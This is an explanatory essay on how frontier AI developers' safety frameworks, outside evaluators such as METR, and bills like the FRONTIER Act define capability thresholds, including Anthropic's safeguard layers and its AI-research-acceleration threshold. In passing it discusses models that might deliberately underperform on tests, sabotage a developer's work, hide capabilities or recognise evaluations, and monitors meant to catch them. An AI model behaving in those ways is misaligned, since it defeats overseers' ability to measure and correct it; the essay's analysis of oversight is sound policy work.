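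For now, even Anthropic asks legislators for a compute threshold. According to 凤凰网, it has called since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The change would cover many efficient models that current laws miss, and a company could still calculate before training whether it would be covered.

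## Dangerous-capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to a model's ability to help cause particular kinds of catastrophe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one. Anthropic's does not contain a compute threshold, although the company wants legislators to use one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

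A developer begins with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause a catastrophe and what currently stops them. It sets a capability threshold at the point where a model would remove that obstacle. Its staff evaluate new models, and senior managers decide whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company applies safeguards it planned in advance.

### From a biological threat to a safeguard

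Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) has two scenarios for biological and chemical weapons. One concerns people with at most a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who do not know how to make and use a weapon. The other concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop a new weapon.

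A model reaches Anthropic's novice threshold if it can "significantly help" novices make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and deploy it. It reaches the specialist threshold if it can replace an expert that a team lacks, from design to dissemination, for a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. For the specialist threshold, Anthropic compares the team's prospects with what they would be if the best AI models were still those of 2023, because each new model would look harmless if compared only with the one before it.

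Neither threshold includes a number, so evaluators have to judge what counts as significant help. One way is to run a novice trial like the one in the Frontier Model Forum's example. Suppose four of 40 people succeed without the model and ten of another 40 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 10 to 25 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase runs from about −1 to 31 percentage points, so the model might not help at all or might help a great deal. Halving the width of that interval would take about 320 participants in total.

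The outcome then depends on the burden of proof. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold. Under that rule, the model in this example could not pass on the trial alone, even though nobody had shown it to be dangerous. Similarly, in May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's biological weapons threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

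Anthropic calls these safeguards ASL-3 protections, after its earlier system of AI Safety Levels. They have four layers, according to the plans on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Access controls let vetted users, such as safety testers, work with fewer restrictions. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers, score each response as the main model writes it and can block it. Slower monitors review conversations again, and a model that is cheap to run passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. Staff also look for and patch new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round the safeguards. Anthropic protects the model's weights against theft as well, though since May 2025 the ASL-3 standard has not covered sophisticated insiders.

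At the specialist threshold, Anthropic plans to extend these protections to more kinds of use and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. It recommends further measures for the whole industry, including security at roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, but does not promise to reach that level by itself.

In practice, the weak point was applying the safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company had not noticed the gap when it assessed this risk in February, and it has since downgraded that assessment (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Contractors are a much smaller group than the public,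 so the added danger was probably modest. A better threshold or a larger trial would not have helped, because the company had already decided that its models needed the safeguard. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic's policy calls for reporting noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described.

Anthropic has also tried to test the classifiers more rigorously. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The company compared this system with the results of its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses, between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to match or beat the hundreds of bounty participants combined, and Anthropic declared in October that it had met this goal. Such a system can find weaknesses in a classifier, but it cannot identify a group of users whom the classifier does not cover.

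### Three frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels in each domain. A model with High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while one with Critical capability could open "unprecedented new pathways". In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats, which is close to Anthropic's novice threshold. Critical includes helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat.

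Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. According to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels call for proportionate assessment and safeguards once a risk is significant but not yet critical.

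| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Biological and chemical weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
| Levels | One threshold per threat, with two for weapons | High and Critical | Tracked, in some domains, and Critical |
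| What a level requires | A list of company safeguards, plus stricter recommendations for the industry | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: also during development | Tracked: proportionate assessment and safeguards. Critical: a full safety review before launch |
| Can it halt development? | Yes, but only in certain competitive situations | By implication at Critical, if safeguards are inadequate | The reviews apply to launches and some internal use, not to training |
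| Main changes in 2025 and 2026 | Dropped its unconditional promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards | Reduced its levels to two; moved persuasion out of the framework | Added manipulation, then the Tracked levels and tighter security |

Which capabilities a framework covers matters as much as where it sets the thresholds. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a Claude model with the same skills would not have reached one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the omission odd, although he understands Anthropic's argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough. OpenAI has only "research categories", with threat models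 still in development, for dangers such as a model that deliberately underperforms on tests.

None of the three frameworks contains a red line. OpenAI's Critical level comes closest because it requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. This implies that OpenAI would have to stop development if it lacked such safeguards. But the 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas its earlier policy ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk.

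Before it launches a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind (2025) requires a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For AI research capabilities, it extended this review to large-scale internal deployments. Version 3.1 of the framework also raised the security standard for misuse risks to "2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. That is well below the level 4 that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry for its most serious thresholds.

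Anthropic's change was the largest. Until February 2026, it promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced this promise with separate plans for the company itself and recommendations for all developers. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that being honest about such constraints is better than making commitments a company would not keep. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

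The current policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the delay must last until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This situation looks unlikely at present, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra trails the best Claude model by only three points on Anthropic's own index. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse, so the duty does not apply if even one of those competitors lacks strong measures. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

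### Automated research and the limits of testing

Anthropic has had the most trouble with the threshold for automated research. The concern is that AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other danger before anyone can prepare for it. In March 2025 the company had two thresholds for this risk, one for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research and one for dramatically faster progress.

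By 10 February 2026, it had become difficult to show that a model was below even the entry-level threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below it, but admitted that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. In such a report, the developer argues that the model is unlikely to misuse its abilities or that staff would catch it if it did, whereas a test result below the threshold is evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

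Two weeks later, Anthropic released version 3.0, which added a threshold for automated research, and published the first of its Risk Reports, which assess all its released models together every three to six months. In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR, which had access to unpublished material, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim, although METR thought later evidence did. One weakness was a survey in which the model's abilities were judged by Anthropic's staff, who know the model well but have an interest in the result. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its answers.

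By the August report, which covers models up to 15 July, the best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how an argument can replace a test in such cases. Its section on misaligned AI argues through a series of numbered claims, including that models probably lack strong hidden capabilities and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from misbehaviour. It acknowledges limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, and includes Claude's own review of the assessment. An argument like this can draw on far more evidence than a test score, but outsiders can't rerun it.

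Anthropic turned to the speed of progress to define its threshold for automated research. Under version 3.4, a company-wide "dramatic acceleration" is one of two ways to meet the threshold. Anthropic must see capabilities improving, or expect them to improve, at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

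In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9² = 81.

In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 means a yearly improvement of about 76-fold (9^1.97), while the threshold factor of 2 means 81-fold (9^2). Anthropic was therefore below its threshold by a margin much too small for any existing measure of AI capability to detect.

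METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR also measured the acceleration up to October and found progress at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In the policy's example, that interval corresponds to a gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold in a year.

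METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That concern is legitimate, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But readers cannot check much of the evidence behind those conclusions, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

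In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She also argues that a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds, because AI research improves algorithms but does not directly add training compute. In the policy's example, if compute still grows threefold, an 81-fold gain requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal progress in one year. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress must run two to three times as fast. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour would have to be four to nine times as productive. She puts the current figure at perhaps ten, since ideas get harder to find, and notes that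 Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve.

Anthropic changed its position on 10 November, stating in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall progress, not on what it had observed in current models. According to the system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, this model probably has not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the amendment is about a trend rather than that one model.

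Counting expected acceleration is sensible because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic admits that it has previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

Meeting the threshold also has modest consequences. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour, and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI systems would check for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Its duty to delay development depends on what competitors do. Determining that a trend meets the threshold also may not make any particular model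 "highly capable", and if it doesn't, neither the review nor the delay would apply yet. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

### What a legal duty to publish and comply adds

These frameworks show that a threshold can be useful without a definition of general intelligence. Evaluators can study whether a model helps a novice make a toxin, whatever else it can do. Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to a general standard. One way to meet it is for models to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. But this standard covers only one profession at one company, and the company knows what those employees do and what it pays them.

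But developers can change their own thresholds. Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026, a week before the date that the August report covers. The threshold no longer includes cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows because other factors offset the gain. Anthropic's reason, that the threshold should capture the start of runaway improvement, is defensible, and there is no sign that the change decided the August result. Still, Anthropic made the change when it was close to the threshold. Its board approves such changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, and a new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it.

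California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company can face a civil penalty if it publishes no framework, skips an assessment it promised, or leaves a promised safeguard switched off. Whether the 11 months without classifiers would count as a violation depends on whether Anthropic promised in its SB 53 framework to cover contractors.

Most of the other problems would remain lawful. A developer may set a high threshold, leave "significantly" undefined or treat a result of 1.97 as below a threshold of 2. It may loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This exemption would probably protect an honest but mistaken judgement that a model is below a threshold.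 A company also complies with its own framework if it matches a rival's dangerous release under an exception in that framework. The EU's Code of Practice goes somewhat further, since the AI Office can object to risk levels it finds too lenient.

A state cannot necessarily enforce developers' best-known safety policies. Anthropic handles the requirements of SB 53 in separate compliance documents, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not use the law's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code, while its *Preparedness Framework* also covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. Breaking a commitment would violate SB 53 only if the company had also made that commitment in its compliance document.

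Anthropic's November determination had legal weight because American securities law makes a company liable for materially false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic therefore had to be careful about what it told investors. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on the company's news or policy pages.

If a law penalizes companies for breaking their safety commitments but not for making weak ones, they have a reason to commit to less. A lawyer advising a developer would prefer "appropriate classifiers" to "classifiers on every conversation", although only the second would have clearly covered the contractors. Legislators could counter this by writing a few minimum safeguards into the statute, or by requiring developers to wait some months before a looser threshold takes effect. With such a delay, Anthropic would have had to judge its July models by the threshold it had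 before 8 July.

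## Who classifies a model and who can move the threshold

In July 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research, and in August it reported that its models were below the new threshold. Anthropic set the threshold, moved it and judged whether its own models had reached it. A law can give these jobs to different people. Developers or a government agency can classify the models, or an outside evaluator can report to someone with the power to act.

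Self-classification works well for anything a developer can count. A company knows its planned training compute before a run begins, and its revenue and spending soon after each month ends. For a capability threshold, the developer still has the best information, but it also has the most room for judgement and an interest in the result. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A regulator with only the public version would not have known how close the judgement was.

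An agency can compare companies, and its decisions are binding. But before a model is released, the agency knows only what the developer tells it or what it has the legal power to demand. After release, its staff can test the model, though by then the public can already use it.

An outside evaluator may have skills that an agency lacks, but usually depends on the developer for access and gets it late. To evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten business days of access to the model from Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. An evaluator with this much access can notice inconsistencies in the developer's account but will struggle to detect omissions.

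### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, combines all three approaches. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. Its compute threshold, like California's, is 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its two upper tiers depend on the revenue and AI spending of a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

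| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Published safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; yearly outside audit of compliance; regular reports on risks from internal use; registration |
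| Very large frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. Most violations cost up to $1 million each, and every day of a violation counts separately. The theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident even if it injures nobody, which is stricter than California's rule.

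Developers place themselves in these tiers. Large developers must register with the Department of Commerce every year, but the department, unlike the European Commission, cannot designate a model or company that falls below the thresholds.

These tests take effect sooner than the revenue test in California's SB 53, because the bill measures both amounts on the first day of each month. But a company has to meet both thresholds. Suppose a laboratory spends $400 million and earns $10 million a month on AI. It enters the middle tier after six months. After 25 months it has spent $10 billion, but its revenue over any 36 months is only $360 million, so it never reaches the top tier, however dangerous its models are.

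### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The aviation and nuclear limits described earlier cap the risk itself, but under the bill a very useful model could pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

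To get a licence as an IVO, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the benchmarks and methods it will use. Each very large developer then hires a licensed IVO and must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. The developer can impose reasonable security rules, and the IVO must disclose any important limits on its access.

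At least every six months, the IVO reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit the findings first. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether the plan is enough. If new evidence overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must file a supplementary report within seven days. If it determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

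The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can mean ten years in prison. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers later models distilled from the restricted one (trained in substantial part on its outputs), even if training them took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

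Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard and letting competing verifiers improve their methods. This is an advantage over a statute that names a particular test, because benchmarks saturate quickly. Competition could also make verifiers lenient, because the developer chooses which one to hire. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities.

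The main protection against this is that an IVO loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to act. Injured people could hardly ever sue an IVO, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

The system would also start slowly. The government has 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and developers must hire an IVO within a year after the government licenses the first suitable one. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the government licensed a suitable IVO on the day the rules were due, developers would have until about the end of June 2028 to hire one. If no organisation qualified, the duty to hire one would never begin.

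### Changes from the June draft

The sponsors developed the bill from a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research funding. The table draws on the draft and on DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | Compute above 10²⁶ and revenue above $50 million in the previous year | Compute above 10²⁶ |
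| Higher tiers | One, at $500 million in revenue | Two, based on revenue and AI spending |
| Who must hire an IVO | Developers in the higher tier | Only very large developers |
| Who licenses IVOs | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Emergency orders | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No |
| Override of state laws | Three years | No time limit |

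The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a Commerce Department office that tests AI models and works on voluntary standards. The draft would have given it a permanent legal basis. Besides licensing IVOs, its director would have received incident reports, evaluated American and foreign models and tracked progress towards "key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence". The FRONTIER Act gives CAISI no role. The Secretary could still assign its staff to help the new Under Secretary, who will need people who can judge the quality of an IVO's testing plan.

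Congress has not passed the bill. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. That month LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. AI bills in general were moving slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

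### What would happen to state laws

Early coverage, including Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), highlighted the draft's three-year override of state laws. The bill's override is permanent but covers only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. On these subjects, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws.

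The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The word "new" makes their inclusion less certain than the sponsors intend, because California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. A court would have to decide.

The override also covers far more developers than the federal duties do, because it protects anyone who trains an AI model of any size. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would need no transparency report under federal law, and California could not require one by lowering its own threshold. A state law that banned a kind of AI system might survive because it wouldn't regulate disclosure, auditing or incident reports, but developers would challenge that reading.

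### Updating a number in American law

The Under Secretary must review the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years, but may only increase them. The bill also directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. An official could therefore conclude that models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations pose a catastrophic risk and publish that conclusion, but have no power to extend the bill to them. This suits people who, like David Sacks, worry that a fixed threshold will eventually cover ordinary companies, but it does not address efficient frontier models such as most of the Claude models of 2026.

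An agency cannot change a numerical limit in a statute by reinterpreting it. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court considered a statute that required permits for sources emitting 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Applying those limits to greenhouse gases would have covered a huge number of small businesses, so the Environmental Protection Agency raised the threshold to 100,000 tons by regulation. The Court ruled that the agency could not rewrite a clear number in a statute, even to avoid an absurd result. This protects a statutory threshold from a hostile or overeager agency, but the threshold stays in force until both houses of Congress and the president agree on a new one, or Congress overrides a veto.

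Under the *Chevron* doctrine (1984), vaguer statutes gave agencies more freedom to interpret them. Since *Loper Bright* ended that doctrine, judges decide what an ambiguous statute means, although they may find the agency's view persuasive. If a statute regulated "highly capable" models without saying who defines them, a judge would ultimately decide what the phrase means. If Congress has expressly told an agency to define a term, courts check that the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons for its choice.

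The major questions doctrine is another obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political significance. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. If the Under Secretary used this power to prohibit every developer from training models above a certain capability, developers would argue that Congress had authorised rules about safety plans, not a cap on AI progress. They would probably win, especially since Trahan's office describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow". An agency that tried to ban superintelligence under an older, general statute would have an even weaker case.

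Under the bill, even a permitted change to the threshold has to go through the usual public comment process and cannot apply until at least 180 days after the final rule. If the comment process took a year and algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, efficiency would have risen more than 14-fold by the time the new threshold applied.

The European Commission can raise or lower a threshold by delegated act, subject to a veto by the Parliament or the member states. Congress can't reserve a similar veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a law. American legislators who distrust an agency therefore have a reason to limit its power in advance, for example by letting it move a threshold in only one direction. They can also require Congress to approve any new definition, as a bill from Senators Hawley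 and Blumenthal would.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Besides a numerical threshold and an agency, capability evidence requires someone to look inside the company. METR did this at Anthropic as an embedded evaluator, which works within a company and sees much of its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

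The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and data on training compute, staffing and employee surveys (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

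When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The scores for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

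Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes what Cotra says were METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, and what Mowshowitz says was its analysis of bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version would not have settled every dispute.

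Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. With access to recent internal models, the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that explanation became much less plausible. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

### Basing a tier on this evidence

If a law placed a company in a stricter tier once AI had doubled the pace of the company's progress, the burden of proof would decide Anthropic's tier, as in the novice trial described earlier. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so neither Anthropic nor the government could show which side of the threshold the company was on. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the government when a developer contests a provisional emergency order.

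The exact wording of the law could also decide the case. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI raises the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times the old rate. A threshold of 2 would leave Anthropic some margin if it applied to the acceleration *caused by AI*, but the case would be very close if it applied to *total* acceleration with AI as the main cause. The law would also have to specify whose models count, since including other developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4.

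A law can deal with secrecy more easily than a voluntary arrangement can. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have a legal right to unredacted material, and the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could demand the full report. They or a participating state attorney general could also challenge a redaction as excessive, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. Without such a law, Congress could subpoena the evidence from Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested and Mowshowitz recommends.

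But the public version could still leave out trade secrets, which would probably cover most of what Anthropic withheld from METR's report. Government officials could act on the full evidence, but everyone else would have to trust them. The bigger problem is that if officials wrongly decide a company is below the threshold, outsiders may never learn that there were grounds to contest the decision. A developer that receives an order, by contrast, can see the evidence and contest it.

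METR's assessment also took 11 weeks, during which a company moving at double speed would make 22 weeks of progress at the old rate. At that speed, an IVO that reported every six months would have to cover what used to be a year of progress in each report. The bill's seven-day deadline for supplementary reports helps if the IVO keeps people inside the company between reports.

Under the FRONTIER Act, faster AI research would not by itself trigger an emergency referral, even if the evidence for it were perfect. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk, like California's, covers only weapons, unsupervised crimes and cyberattacks, and loss of control. An IVO that found AI had tripled the pace of a company's research would have grounds for a referral only if it could connect the acceleration to one of those dangers.

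## Definitions of AGI and superintelligence tested as statutory language

A rule about the speed of a company's research refers to something that evaluators have tried to measure, but a ban on AGI or superintelligence has to define a kind of system that may not exist yet. In September 2026, OpenAI's president suggested that his company had just released an AGI, and other experts disagreed.

### Four demands on a legal definition

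Anyone a law can punish needs notice, meaning they must be able to tell before acting whether the law forbids the act. If a law bans development, the act is training, so a test that requires a finished model comes too late. A court or agency must also be able to apply the definition to evidence and reach the same result as another competent court would. The definition should cover the systems that worried the legislators and no others. Developers should not be able to escape it by making changes that leave a system just as dangerous.

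The US Constitution requires laws to give fair notice of what they prohibit. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury. The Court accepted that judges can assess the risk of what a defendant actually did, but this law made them imagine the typical version of a crime and guess its risk. A ban on systems with the potential to match humans could raise a similar problem, because a judge might have to imagine what a model would do under conditions nobody has tried. Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil penalties and business regulation, so such a ban might survive a challenge if it carried civil fines instead of prison sentences.

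The four demands conflict. A compute threshold gives excellent notice but misses many capable models. A ban on "AI that could overpower humanity" describes the worry exactly, but no agency could safely test for that ability.

### Which humans, and which tasks

Most definitions compare AI with people, but they differ on which people. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects examples. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed in 2022 that AGI should have resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Another definition in the paper requires AI to perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans".

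Suppose an agency gives a model ten tests. The model outscores the median adult on nine, the median trained professional on four and the best living person on one. It matches humans "across most tasks" if the legal standard is ordinary adults, but not if the standard is professionals or champions. If the statute uses only the word "human", a judge must decide which group applies after the developer has trained the model.

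"Most" also requires a list of tasks, and how drafters divide it can determine the result. On a list of ten broad subjects, a model that passes mathematics and two others passes 30 percent. If the drafters split mathematics into 20 topics, the list has 29 entries and the same model passes 22, or 76 percent. A capability index avoids the comparison with people, but someone still has to decide the score at which AGI begins.

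### Economic definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). An advantage of this definition is that legislators care about economically valuable work and statisticians already study it. But the value of work changes, partly because of AI. Suppose AI systems can do work worth $60 of every $100 that an economy produces. Competition then cuts the price of that work by two-thirds, to $20, while the other $40 of work keeps its price. The same systems now do only a third of the work by value (20 ÷ 60), so they no longer meet the definition.

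Drafters could prevent this by fixing the list of jobs and wages in a particular year. They would then have to choose whether to define AGI by what AI could do or by what employers use it for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers that covered both kinds of milestone. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment. Both dates now look far too late, but the 69-year gap shows how much the wording matters.

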